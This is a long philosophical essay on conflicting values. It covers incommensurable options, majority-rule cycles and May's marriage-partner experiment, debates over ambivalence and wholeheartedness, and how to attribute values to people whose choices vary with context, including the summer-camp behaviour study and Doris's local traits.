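All these methods can leave her with a tie, which a small change in either answer should break. But a small change doesn't settle every conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kay, who doesn't think a six-day beach holiday with her children is better or worse than a two-month painting course. If the two were equally good for her, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better. Yet even then she may think neither is better. Her options are then incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

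The woman may be in the same position. At first, neither telling her friend the truth nor comforting him seemed better. Offering to stay with him all evening after telling him is kinder than telling him and leaving, but it still may not make telling him better than comforting him. Sen and the philosopher Isaac Levi both held that an agent can act rationally while such a conflict remains unresolved, so she doesn't have to finish ranking her values before she speaks.

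They disagree about which options she may choose. Suppose she has three possible replies, which her two values score as follows:

| | Frankness | Gentleness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him the truth | 10 | 0 |
| Tell him a comforting lie | 0 | 10 |
| Change the subject | 2 | 2 |

Sen's rule permits any option that isn't worse than another available option. If one reply is worse than another only when it scores lower on both values, she may change the subject, since that is kinder than the truth and less deceptive than the lie. Levi's stricter rule, set out in *Hard Choices* (1986), permits only options that are best under at least one way of resolving the conflict that she hasn't ruled out, including compromises between her values. However she divides the weight between frankness and gentleness, either the truth or the lie scores at least 5, so changing the subject is never best. A carefully worded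 answer that scored 7 on both values would be best if frankness had between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight, so Levi's rule would permit it.

Both rules allow her to tell the truth or to lie, and we can't predict from either rule which she will do. She can tell one mourner the truth and lie to another in exactly the same situation without changing her values. When she lies, nothing has overridden her frankness, because her values never ranked gentleness above it.

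This freedom has a risk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Broome's discussion of Abraham. God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and the example assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and he may reasonably turn back at the foot of it. But turning back there is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged Isaac's trust. The woman could do something similar if she started to tell her friend the truth, saw his face, and then insisted that nobody could have known. She would have deceived him after already hurting him with what she had begun to say.

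### Settling by majority

With more than two considerations, she might choose the reply that most of them favour. Suppose her friend's mother wants him to know the truth, but not until after the funeral. The woman now cares about frankness, gentleness and loyalty to his mother, and she is considering three replies:

- A: tell him now.
- B: say that they will talk about it after the funeral.
- C: tell him that he couldn't have done anything.

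By frankness, the order is telling him now (A), waiting (B), then lying (C). Loyalty to his mother gives BCA, because she most wants to wait and least wants him told now. Gentleness gives CAB, because the lie would comfort him and suspense would be even crueller than telling him.

Frankness and gentleness favour A over B, frankness and loyalty favour B over C, and loyalty and gentleness favour C over A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each consideration ranks the options consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among voters in 1785, and *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* uses the same three rankings to show that majority rule can be intransitive.

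A money pump could exploit the preferences of a woman who settled conflicts this way. Her answer would also depend on the order in which she thought of the replies. If she first compared A with B and then compared the winner with C, she would choose C. If she started with B and C, she would choose A, and if she started with C and A, she would choose B.

The circle arises because majority choice ignores how strongly each consideration favours a reply. Suppose replies A, B and C score 10, 6 and 0 on frankness, 0, 5 and 4 on loyalty, and 2, 0 and 5 on gentleness. Each consideration ranks the replies as before, but the totals are 12, 11 and 9, so A beats B and B beats C. Totals can't produce a circle, because if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is also higher than C's.

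That protection depends on giving each reply its own score. If the weight of a consideration depends on which two options we are comparing, weighing can produce a circle too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jay, who is choosing between a very stimulating job with low pay, a somewhat stimulating job with decent pay, and a dull job with very good pay. He prefers the first job to the second and the second to the third, because each time the extra money is too little to make up for a duller job. But he prefers the third to the first, because the difference in pay between them is large. Suppose each step in stimulation counts for 1, while one step in pay counts for 0.5 and two steps count for 3. Then the more stimulating job wins each of the first two comparisons by 1 to 0.5 and loses the last by 3 to 2.

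The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such circles in people's choices. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners. The decision theorist Fishburn gives the descriptions:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
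| y | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The students saw the partners two at a time, on different occasions. They had to choose one from each pair, even if they were indifferent. Seventeen of them, or about 27 per cent, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. In each pair they had chosen the partner who was better in two of the three respects, and May concluded that they were following a majority of their criteria.

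All seventeen of May's students who chose in a circle did so in the direction that majority choice predicts, which is hard to explain by carelessness. If every student had tossed a coin for each choice, a similar number, about 15 or 16, would have chosen in a circle, but about half of those circles would have run the other way, from x to z to y and back to x.

The other 45 students made choices that fit a single ranking, so at most a minority of the students used majority choice. The choice of a spouse was also hypothetical for all of them. The experiment is therefore limited evidence for May's broad claim that in many economic situations theories of utility can't describe people's preferences "even to an approximation".

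Other experiments have given mixed results. The sociologist Arnold Rose showed 74 students every possible pair from a list of 13 crimes and asked which crime in each pair was more serious, then repeated the test two months later. Almost all of them made some circular judgements, but more than 90 per cent of the circles in the first round did not recur in the second. Amos Tversky found circular choices among gambles in 1969, but when later experimenters offered the same gambles to hundreds of people, very few repeated a circular pattern.

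Circular choices seem to be more common when the options are designed to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, constructed lotteries from a paradox about chance and found that circular choices could be the most common pattern. In one version of the paradox, the first lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, the second pays 1, 6 or 8, and the third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third, and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle, although all three pay 5 on average.

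Some theorists don't think that people with circular preferences are making a mistake. *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991) surveys models that allow such preferences, and Fishburn believed that reasonable people sometimes have them. Jay may well think, on reflection, that small differences in pay don't matter to him and large ones do. The woman is harder to defend if her reply depends on which two answers she happened to compare first, because she presumably doesn't think that the order should affect what she tells her friend.

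### Values and stronger impulses

Two women might both give the gentle answer on Wednesday. The first gives it because the truth would hurt the man badly and he doesn't need to know it yet. The second gives it because she sees tears in his eyes and her pity overwhelms everything else. She would have told him the truth if dark glasses had hidden his tears.

We could assign both women a 3 for frankness and a 5 for gentleness. For the first, the numbers represent how much she thinks each consideration matters in this case. For the second, they represent how strong each impulse was. To tell the women apart, we have to ask what would have changed their answers. The first would have answered differently if the truth had been less painful or more urgent, and she would say that these things should matter. The second would have answered differently if she hadn't seen his tears, even though he would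 have been suffering just as much. Unless she thinks visible suffering matters more than hidden suffering, her answer reflects which impulse was stronger rather than how much she values frankness and gentleness. In this she resembles William, whose manners depend on the smell of chocolate.

Feelings don't have to conflict with values in this way. A hospice nurse may have learned to feel more pity when a patient will suffer more, and a stronger need for honesty when a patient has decisions to make. She may answer without deliberating, following whichever feeling is stronger. If her feelings respond to what she cares about, her answer reflects her values as much as if she had thought about it for an hour.

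In other cases, the agent has already weighed the considerations, and something else determines the answer. Suppose the woman has decided that her friend should hear the truth, but her throat tightens and she murmurs that nobody could have known. Her nerves have masked her frankness, much as exhaustion might have done on Monday. Gentleness hasn't overridden it, because she had already weighed gentleness and found that it counted for less. Her gentle answer is therefore no evidence that she ranks gentleness higher.

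If her values don't rank one answer above the other, she may have to choose on impulse. That isn't a failure, since her values permit both answers, but choosing the gentle one doesn't show that she cares more about gentleness. She might later decide to treat all mourners as she treated this one, perhaps because she wants her friends to know what to expect from her. Only then would gentleness take priority in her value system.

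## Whether conflicting values are a fault in the agent

After the woman has answered her grieving friend, she may still endorse both frankness and gentleness, and not wish she had less of either. Some philosophers would say that something is wrong with her even if she gave the best answer available, because she ought to know which of the two values she really sides with.

### Frankfurt and Korsgaard on being of one mind

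The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will, but he meant something narrower than mixed feelings. *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, by Ventham and Coninx, takes its definition of ambivalence from him. Under this definition, a person is ambivalent only if her opposed tendencies both belong to her own will and no change in her circumstances would end the conflict between them. Williams calls such a conflict necessary.

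Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, describe a recovering addict who craves a drug but judges it best not to take it. He is tempted rather than ambivalent because he has taken a side. William is in the same position if he disapproves of his greed even while he reaches for the banana. Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted if she is fully on one side of any such conflict, however strong the opposing desire remains, so becoming wholehearted needn't make her calmer.

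In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero gives the example of Sally, who has two conflicting commitments. She would find a career in philosophy fulfilling, but she could give far more to charity if she worked in Silicon Valley. She endorses both commitments and hasn't taken a side. She doesn't prefer one career to the other, nor does she like them equally.

Frankfurt thinks there is no single answer to what someone like Sally really wants. Whatever she chooses, part of her will opposes it, so no decision can fully express her will. He also thinks she will undermine her own efforts. He calls her condition "a sort of incoherent greed" and considers it as irrational as holding contradictory beliefs. He grants that ambivalence is sometimes reasonable, and even wise, but regards it in those cases as a necessary evil.

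Christine Korsgaard, another American philosopher, argues that a person must be unified to act at all. If someone knocks a woman's elbow, her arm moves, but she hasn't done anything. Korsgaard thinks much the same is true when one force inside a person simply overpowers the others. For a movement to be her action, it has to come from her as a whole, so she needs principles that unify her. Like Plato, Korsgaard compares a person to a city. A city goes to war when it decides to in the way its constitution requires, not when one faction attacks a neighbouring town.

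This is a good reason to doubt that the woman really acts if her pity just overwhelms her. But a city with a constitution can contain parties with opposed aims, and the party that loses a vote doesn't have to disband. If the woman accepts some way of deciding between frankness and gentleness, her answer can come from her as a whole while she still values both. So Korsgaard's argument seems to require a unified way of deciding, which she can have even if her values conflict.

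Frankfurt wants a person to be wholehearted. Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, takes this to mean that the considerations she has rejected no longer count for her at all. Gunnarsson contrasts this with what he calls residual ambivalence, in which she makes a choice but still sees what she gave up as a loss. He thinks most of Frankfurt's critics are defending residual ambivalence.

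Someone with residual ambivalence has settled what to do, so it is less clear that she will defeat herself. If Sally becomes a philosopher and is sorry about the money she can't give away, she still has a plan, though she may pursue it less effectively than a zealot would. Brunero grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that rationality doesn't require us to take the most effective means to our ends. A professor might fill his seminar most effectively by promising everyone good grades, but he isn't irrational if he uses a less effective method, because he values other things too, as Sally does.

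### Marino on values that cannot coexist

Marino (2011), in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*, argues that holding inconsistent valuations need not be irrational or self-undermining. She counts valuations as inconsistent when the things valued can't coexist in any possible world, which resembles Marcus's definition of inconsistency for rules.

Sally's valuations are consistent by this definition, because philosophers could have earned as much as software engineers. Ventham and Coninx defend ambivalence with the example of Aoife, an academic who can advance only by moving to an institute in Italy but wants to stay near her partner, family and friends. Her valuations are consistent too, since the institute could have been in her home town. Frankfurt might therefore say that neither woman is ambivalent in his sense, and that a defence of them doesn't count against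 his view.

Marino's defence covers harder cases. Suppose a woman wants her brother to win a prize because she loves him, and wants him not to win it because she is tired of coming second to him. If all she really wants is some success of her own, her valuations are consistent, because they could both do well. But if she values his losing for its own sake, no possible world contains everything she values, since he can't both win and lose.

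If a person has contradictory beliefs, at least one of them is false, so she is already mistaken. The sister can be equally certain that something she values won't happen, but so can Sally or anyone else who values more than she can have. The sister would miss out on something in every possible world and Sally only in some, but this doesn't help Sally, who lives in one of them. If Sally isn't irrational for wanting more than she will get, it is hard to see why the sister is.

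The sister would undermine herself if she helped her brother prepare in the morning and hid his notes in the afternoon. The fault would then be in her actions, as it is when Clara keeps paying to swap her tickets. But valuing something doesn't oblige a person to pursue it at every opportunity, so the sister can help her brother, leave his notes alone, and be partly sorry whatever the judges decide.

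There is something unpleasant about hoping that he loses. But the fault is in one of her values, not in the combination. She could become consistent by ceasing to love him, and that would make her worse. Marino concludes that "an internally divided self can be a fully rational and good self", which allows that some divided people are neither.

### When being divided is the right response

Feldman and Hazlett argue that it is sometimes fitting to have opposed desires. A holiday in Norway would be good because it would be pleasant, and bad because it would be expensive. They assume that something is bad if and only if it would be good for it not to happen, so it would be good to go and also good not to go. They also hold that it is fitting to desire something if and only if it is good, so it is fitting both to want to go and to want not to go. Someone who only wanted to go would be missing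 what is bad about the holiday.

Feldman and Hazlett think conflicting desires can both be correct, unlike contradictory beliefs. But a holiday may be good only *in some respect* and bad in another, and evidence can point both ways too. A detective may have some evidence that the butler is guilty and some that he is innocent. We might compare conflicting desires to the detective's evidence instead of to beliefs. Frankfurt could then accept everything Feldman and Hazlett say about desires, since he allows a wholehearted person to have opposed desires as long as she takes a side.

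On one definition, a person is ambivalent if she has opposed desires and doesn't judge either outcome to be better. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child may want to raise a family, but also want to sleep through the night and worry about the world the child would grow up in. She might think the two lives are equally good, or that nobody can compare them. She might be unable to tell which is better, or expect that having a child would change the values she is judging by. In each case it would be unreasonable for her to judge that one life is better, although she still has to choose.

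A woman torn between her independence and having a child could make herself wholehearted by deciding that her parents had foisted the wish for a child on her. Feldman and Hazlett doubt that this would be an improvement. The wish might stay as strong as ever, and she would now feel alienated from it. If she really values both her independence and continuing her family line, she would also be betraying one of her own values.

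*In Praise of Ambivalence* (Coates 2022) answers three charges against ambivalent people: that they can't resolve their wills in the way autonomy requires, that they can't fully affirm their lives and choices, and that they act in self-defeating ways and so lack integrity.

He denies that ambivalence prevents resolve, and recent work on self-control supports him. *Value-deflationist self-control* (Koi, 2026) defines self-control as keeping one's behaviour in line with one's intention despite a competing motivation. On the usual view, it means sticking to the option one has judged better, so it requires such a judgement. Koi describes Jenny, a professional athlete who has judged it best to retire but keeps to her painful training, her diet and her sleep schedule. This takes self-control, even though it goes against her judgement. If self-control doesn't require a judgement about what is best,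 Sally can enrol in graduate school without ranking her options and use self-control to keep going on the days when she thinks about charity.

Coates argues that an ambivalent person can still affirm her choices in ways that matter. Aoife might be glad of her life in Italy and think it worth what she gave up, while still acknowledging the loss. He also denies that ambivalence must be self-defeating. He thinks that autonomy, meaning and integrity all require normative competence, which is skill at recognising and responding to what matters, and that this competence often makes people ambivalent. Aoife would decide more easily if she felt no pull towards home, but only because she had overlooked something that matters.

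Ventham and Coninx add that ambivalence can help a person choose well, because desires direct attention. Since Aoife wants both lives, she listens when people talk about Italy and keeps imagining what she would miss at home. They concede that this can mislead her, for example if the job in Italy no longer exists. They also report research suggesting that, for people who want both to die and to live, strengthening their ambivalence can sometimes help prevent suicide. Frankfurt could reply that ambivalence in such cases is a necessary evil that does some good. He would find it harder to say that about Aoife if being torn is part of seeing accurately what each life offers her.

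### What being divided can cost

A defender of wholeheartedness can accept that opposed values are often accurate, but add that a person has to run her own life as well as notice what is good. Bratman holds that we govern ourselves only if our thought and action follow from a place where we stand. Brunero's son intends to go for a bike ride and knows that he must intend to do his chores first, but doesn't intend to do them. Bratman would say that the son is partly for the ride and partly against it, so he doesn't stand anywhere on the matter. Our reasons to govern ourselves are therefore reasons to avoid incoherent intentions. If ambivalence also leaves a person with nowhere to stand, they are reasons to avoid ambivalence.

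Brunero objects that incoherent people sometimes have a clear stand. In his example, he intends to propose changes to his department's graduate programme and knows that he must circulate a draft first. But he gets distracted, never forms the intention to prepare one, and is furious with himself. He is incoherent, but he clearly supports the changes.

He also objects that Bratman's argument proves too much. The day before the bike ride, his son came out of school for the last time, happy about the summer and sad to leave his teacher. There was nothing wrong with those mixed feelings, but there is something wrong with his attitude to his chores. Similarly, Sally doesn't seem to have a weighty reason to become wholehearted about philosophy. Brunero doesn't think these objections are fatal. For instance, self-governance might also require people to act on the stand they take, which would explain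 what is wrong with the professor. But a defender of Bratman would still have to explain why Sally is exempt.

One explanation is that Sally does have a standpoint, in which she favors both philosophy and charity and opposes giving up either lightly. She can govern herself from that standpoint if she makes a plan that takes both into account, such as becoming a philosopher and giving away what she can.

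Some people, however, can't make any plan. Blumenthal-Barby, in *Ambivalence Autonomy Compatibilism*, argues that this paralysing ambivalence always reduces a person's autonomy, although residual ambivalence does not. Koi describes agents in a double bind, who struggle both to rank their options and to control their behaviour. So being able to control oneself while ambivalent doesn't guarantee success. As Brunero says, how often ambivalence makes people less effective is a question for psychologists and sociologists.

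Close relationships may need more than a settled plan. Zillmer (2008), in *The Unity of Identity*, argues that conflict within a person's identity undermines commitment and valuing between romantic partners, as well as autonomy and integrity. Suppose a man has decided to stay with his wife and treats her well, but still endorses his wish to leave. She may reasonably feel that she is missing something, even if he never acts on that wish. Ambivalence can therefore do harm even without indecision. This gives him a reason to hope that he will come to want only to stay, but it doesn't give Sally a reason to want only philosophy, because her doubts can't hurt a career.

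### Values that never meet

Marta sits on the admissions panel of a popular school. When a father rings to mention his friend on the board, she thinks no parent should use connections to get a child ahead of others. When she is with her sister, she thinks parents should do whatever they can for their children, and she urges her sister to ring an old friend who runs a youth orchestra with a long waiting list. She endorses each view when it is active. No possible world contains both a parent making such a call and no parent making one, so her valuations are inconsistent by Marino's definition. But the two views have never come to mind together, and she has never felt any conflict.

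Her colleague Ines holds the same two values. Ines has a son on the orchestra's waiting list and knows the man who runs it, and she has been torn for months about whether to ring him.

Ratcliffe (2026), in *Emotional Self-Dissonance*, helps to explain how Marta can be so comfortable. He argues that our projects, relationships and habits together determine how things matter to us, and that different parts of this structure are salient in different contexts, such as work and home. Tensions within it are inevitable, and they can exist before we feel them. We may feel them as guilt, or only as a sense of being awkward or fake. *Attachments and the Moral Psychology of Internal Conflicts* describes a woman of faith and science who grows anxious and irritable after realising that her belief in free will conflicts with her deterministic view of the universe. Her beliefs were already incompatible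 before she noticed.

Frankfurt's definition of ambivalence includes unconscious tendencies, so it may apply to Marta as well as to Ines. If his complaint is that ambivalence makes people ineffective, Marta is better off, because she turns the father down and encourages her sister without hesitating. But if he requires her to take a side in the conflict, she is no better off than Ines and may be worse off, since she hasn't noticed the conflict. On Korsgaard's view, too, Marta may seem to act as a whole only because she overlooks half of what she values. She has no principle that covers both the office and the kitchen.

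Marta resembles someone who responds to ambivalence with what Gunnarsson calls division. He imagines an undercover policeman who has come to value life in the Mafia as well as police work. If the man chose division, he would stop asking which life was better and pursue each separately and wholeheartedly. Gunnarsson prefers what he calls radical ambivalence, in which the man lives both lives but keeps trying to decide between them. Gunnarsson thinks this is sometimes the only way to be true to oneself. Marta does neither, because she never asked which of her values were better.

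If Marino is right, the inconsistency in Marta's values needn't be a fault, and the same goes for Ines. But in a later book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World*, Marino says we should fit our many values into an outlook we can apply consistently to all cases. Marta treats the father and her sister differently without a reason, so even those who defend ambivalence have less reason to approve of her.

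Feldman and Hazlett mention a person who wants to eat foie gras only when he manages not to think about the goose. They don't count him as a good example of ambivalence, because an ambivalent person keeps both sides in view. Marta is like him, except that she ignores one side without trying. At work, she overlooks that the father on the phone loves his child just as her sister does. At her sister's, she overlooks that another child on the orchestra's waiting list has parents with no connections. Ines sees both facts. She is much less happy than Marta, but she is the better agent by Feldman and Hazlett's standard, and by Coates's.

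Marta would be easier to defend if her conflicting values didn't affect what she does. Brunero points out that we have no reason to take a stand on matters that will never bear on our actions, such as the best autumn route from Bangor to Caribou for someone who won't be driving in northern Maine. Marta's values do affect her actions, and other people's children gain or lose as a result. But if she left the panel, and only novels about patronage at the French court ever triggered her disapproval of connections, she would have very little reason to resolve the conflict, even though her values would be as inconsistent as before.

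## How to attribute values to an agent whose choices vary with context

We know what Marta values only because she is an invented character. Her colleagues would have to work it out from what she says and does. Suppose one of them heard her turn down the father on the phone, and later heard her urge her sister to ring the man who runs the orchestra. Several explanations would fit what he heard. She might have inconsistent values, she might think connections matter less in music than in schools, or her love for her sister might make her forget her principles.

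### Three readings of Joe's lunch

Philosophers of economics often discuss a man called Joe, who has to choose between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Suppose he takes the fruit whenever he eats alone and the cake whenever he eats with his colleagues, who always have cake. He orders from a printed menu when he is alone, but when they eat together, someone puts a cake on the table before they order.

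On a *conditional* reading, Joe has one set of values. He likes to share what other people are eating, and in company this matters more to him than his health. When he is alone, there is nobody to share with, so he eats what is good for him. He agrees with this policy both alone and in company.

On an *alternating* reading, he switches between two sets of values. When he is alone, he thinks his health matters more than the pleasure of eating cake. Being with other people switches him to the other set, and he then thinks the pleasure matters more, even for lunches he will eat alone.

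On an *interference* reading, the agent has one set of values, which ranks fruit above cake at every lunch. But seeing a cake makes him crave it, and he gives in.

Watching more lunches of the same two kinds won't help us choose among these readings. We need to see Joe order when there is company but no cake in sight, or when he is choosing for a lunch unlike the one he is having:

| | Conditional | Alternating | Interference |
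|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, ordering for tomorrow's lunch with his colleagues | cake | fruit | fruit |
| With his colleagues, ordering today's lunch from a printed menu | cake | cake | fruit |
| With his colleagues, ordering from a printed menu for a lunch alone tomorrow | fruit | cake | fruit |

In each row, one reading differs from the other two, and it is a different one each time. If one of the three is right, we can work out which from any two rows. Joe could also be a mixture of them, for example if he likes to share but can't resist a cake in front of him, and then we would need more rows.

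The two readings also have different implications for what would be good for Joe. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein begin their book *Nudge* with Carolyn, who runs school cafeterias and finds that she can change what people eat by rearranging the food. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, makes Joe one of her customers. If the conditional reading is right, Carolyn should leave the cake on the table, because Joe already gets what he wants at every lunch, but she would help him by hiding it if the interference reading is right.

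If the alternating reading is right, hiding the cake helps Joe as he is when alone at the expense of Joe as he is in company, so Carolyn would have to find a fair compromise. With two dishes, she might count the contexts in which he prefers each one, but with three or more she faces a problem that Kenneth Arrow identified in 1951. His theorem is about voters, but it also holds if the "voters" are one man in several contexts. Carolyn might want a rule that combines any rankings Joe could have in his various contexts into one consistent ranking, follows his rankings whenever they all agree, and compares two dishes only by how he ranks those two. Arrow proved that under any such rule, a single context determines the ranking every time. To avoid this, Carolyn would need to know how much Joe cares about each dish in each context, as well as how he ranks them.

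### Charity

Before we see Joe in any new contexts, we might prefer the conditional reading because it makes the best sense of him. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both held that trying to make sense of someone is part of interpreting them, Davidson in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and Lewis in a 1974 paper with the same title.

Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out a stranger's beliefs and the meanings of his words at the same time. Suppose the stranger utters a certain sentence whenever it rains. This is evidence that the sentence means "it's raining" only if he usually believes it's raining when it is. If we put no limits on what he might believe, his sentence could mean anything. So the interpreter has to assume that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson applied it to preferences too, and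 thought that if we could find no coherent pattern in what a creature does, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs or desires.

Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's constraints is that Karl should have the beliefs and desires that a person with his history ought to have. Another is that they should give Karl good reasons for what he does.

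These constraints can conflict. The conditional reading gives Joe a good reason for every lunch he orders. But suppose he eats the cake miserably and curses himself on the way back to his desk. If he ate it because he wanted to share a meal with his colleagues, the lunch makes sense but the cursing doesn't. The interference reading explains the cursing, but it implies that he acted against his own values. An interpreter has to make sense of everything about Joe, including his regrets, and the reading that best justifies his choices may make his feelings seem absurd.

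When we look for coherence in a person's choices, we may partly impose it instead of discovering it. We can always find a ranking that fits her choices if we describe the options finely enough, so we learn nothing about her merely by finding one.

Davidson compared preferences to lengths. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If three measurements seemed to violate this rule, we would conclude that we had measured badly or that a rod had changed, rather than that the rule was false. But we can imagine a world in which objects stretched and shrank whenever anyone moved them. People there could still write down lengths, but they could never use them to work out whether a table would fit through a door. We discovered that our own world isn't like this.

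We have some choice about whether to look for coherent values in Joe, but we can't choose whether the values we find will predict his next lunch. If we say he wants to share, and he then orders fruit from the printed menu while his colleagues all order cake, we have made a mistake. We could keep the conditional reading by adding that he likes to share only when he can see the cake, but each such addition makes our next prediction less likely to be right.

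A harder case would be two readings that agreed about everything Joe would do, say and feel in any possible context. We might then doubt that there was any fact about which was right. But Lewis wrote that if someone proved that two attributions could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He offered this as a creed rather than the conclusion of an argument. We don't need to share it to choose among the three readings of Joe, because they make different predictions.

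### Minds in fragments

The principle of charity may not require us to interpret an agent as a single coherent person. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, but Lewis didn't come to believe everything.

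He explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments. Each fragment was consistent, and he relied on different fragments in different situations, so he never used all three beliefs at once. When he put them together, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga argue that we can't describe a person's state of mind just by listing the information she has, because information may be available to her for one purpose and not for another. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet immediately recognize that "dreamt" is one. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a person with an access table, which lists the information available to her for each task or prompt.

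We could draw up a similar table for valuations. Marta's would have one row for the admissions office and another for her sister's kitchen. This alternating reading lets us interpret her charitably in each place without pretending that she has a single view of both.

Anyone's behaviour will fit such a table if we give every occasion its own row. To avoid this, we might ask that a fragment explain more than the behaviour that led us to suppose it was there. If company affects only Joe's choice of dessert, it seems excessive to credit him with a second set of values. But if he also spends more, skips the gym and finds cautious people dull when he is with his colleagues, it is useful to say that company triggers a different outlook.

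Lewis's story suggests another test, which is to bring the fragments together. Suppose someone reminds Joe, just as he orders the cake, of what he says about his health when he is alone. On the conditional reading, he has nothing to reconsider. On the interference reading, he agrees with the reminder but may order the cake anyway. On the alternating reading, he finds that he disagrees with himself and has to settle the disagreement.

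Joe need not resolve the conflict by giving something up, as Lewis did. He might go on valuing both his health and his pleasures and become ambivalent, as Ines is about ringing the man who runs the orchestra. Bringing a person's fragments together may therefore make her aware of a conflict without resolving it.

Davidson also came to think that we sometimes have to divide a mind to make sense of it. In a 1982 paper on irrationality, he considered people who act against their better judgement. Something in the person's mind must cause the action without being a good enough reason for it. Davidson compared this to one person affecting another. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my wish causes you to come in, but it isn't your reason. He suggested that one part of a mind can affect another in the same way. Joe's craving could be like this. So a divided mind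 may have one part that merely disturbs another, as on the interference reading, or it may have parts that each have their own values and take turns.

### The children at the summer camp

On every reading, Joe's behaviour varies in a regular way. If being with others led him to eat cake one month and fruit the next, for no reason, we would have little to interpret. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists found people's behaviour discouragingly irregular. In a large study of honesty published in 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found that children who were honest in one setting were often dishonest in another very similar one. Later researchers often treated such variation as error and averaged it out.

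Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright suspected that the variation itself had a pattern. They observed children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks at a residential summer camp, and published their results in 1994. Mischel and Shoda (1995) describe the method in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*. The researchers first asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted any conditions in the descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They used these conditions to choose five situations to watch for: another child approaching in a friendly way, an adult giving praise, another child teasing or threatening, an adult giving a warning, and an adult punishing the child with "time out" from the group.

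Observers spent an average of 167 hours on each child, recording how the child responded in these situations. Most children are probably more aggressive when teased than when praised. To exclude this shared difference, the researchers scored each child against the average for the same situation. A child who scored 0 for being teased was as aggressive as the average child when teased, and a child who scored 1 was one standard deviation more aggressive.

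This gave each child a profile of high and low scores across the five situations. The researchers drew up each profile twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two versions. A correlation of 1 would mean the highs and lows had exactly the same pattern both times. If the variation were only noise, the correlations should average about zero.

One boy or girl, whom the researchers call Child 9, was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than most when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive, compared with other children, when another child was friendly, and not especially aggressive when an adult gave a warning. The correlations were 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. The averages for the group were as follows:

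| | All five situations | The three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | – | 0.32 |

All of the averages for five situations were statistically significant. Those for whining and prosocial talk in the three unpleasant situations were not. (The researchers couldn't calculate a figure for physical aggression across all five, because hardly any child hit anyone after an adult's praise.)

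These correlations are modest. Squaring 0.47 gives about 0.22, so even for verbal aggression, a typical child's profile on one set of occasions would account for only about a fifth of the variation on the other. Some of the rest is presumably measurement error. But the average correlations are clearly too high for the variation to be pure noise. Mischel and Shoda conclude that a person's character lies partly in her "if … then" patterns ("behavioural signatures"), and that averaging across situations removes them.

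The results support the idea that people have standing dispositions with particular triggers. They don't show what the children valued, because each of three readings predicts a stable profile. Child 28 may always want other children to keep their distance. Or another child's approach may trigger a suspicious outlook that Child 28 otherwise lacks. Or Child 28 may long for friends and panic when another child approaches.

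Mischel and Shoda also re-examined data on the conscientiousness of 63 college students, whom researchers had observed in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent from one situation to another than the rest. But their profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the other students' profiles were hardly stable. So someone who says she is consistent may be right about her pattern even though her behaviour varies a great deal. The woman who is frank with her friends and gentle with the grieving could call herself consistent in this sense.

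### Doris's doubts

The philosopher John Doris draws a more sceptical conclusion in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002). He distinguishes stability, which is behaving the same way in similar situations over time, from consistency, which is showing a trait across very different situations, including those that make it hard. Doris cites the camp study as evidence of stability. But Aristotelian philosophers expect a virtue to be consistent, so an honest person should tell the truth to both strangers and friends, even when it is to their own disadvantage.

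The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* sets out an argument made by John Doris and Gilbert Harman. They argue that if most people had the traditional virtues and vices, careful experiments would show most of them behaving accordingly. The experiments don't show this, so they conclude that most people don't have those traits.

Doris thinks that people have "local traits" instead. Someone may be reliably helpful in one situation and reliably unhelpful in another that is surprisingly similar. He expects these traits to be very narrow, and he expects the same person to have both admirable and deplorable ones. He sees a personality as a fragmented collection of them. This resembles the alternating reading, except that Joe had two large sets of values, while Doris's view gives a person a great many small sets of dispositions.

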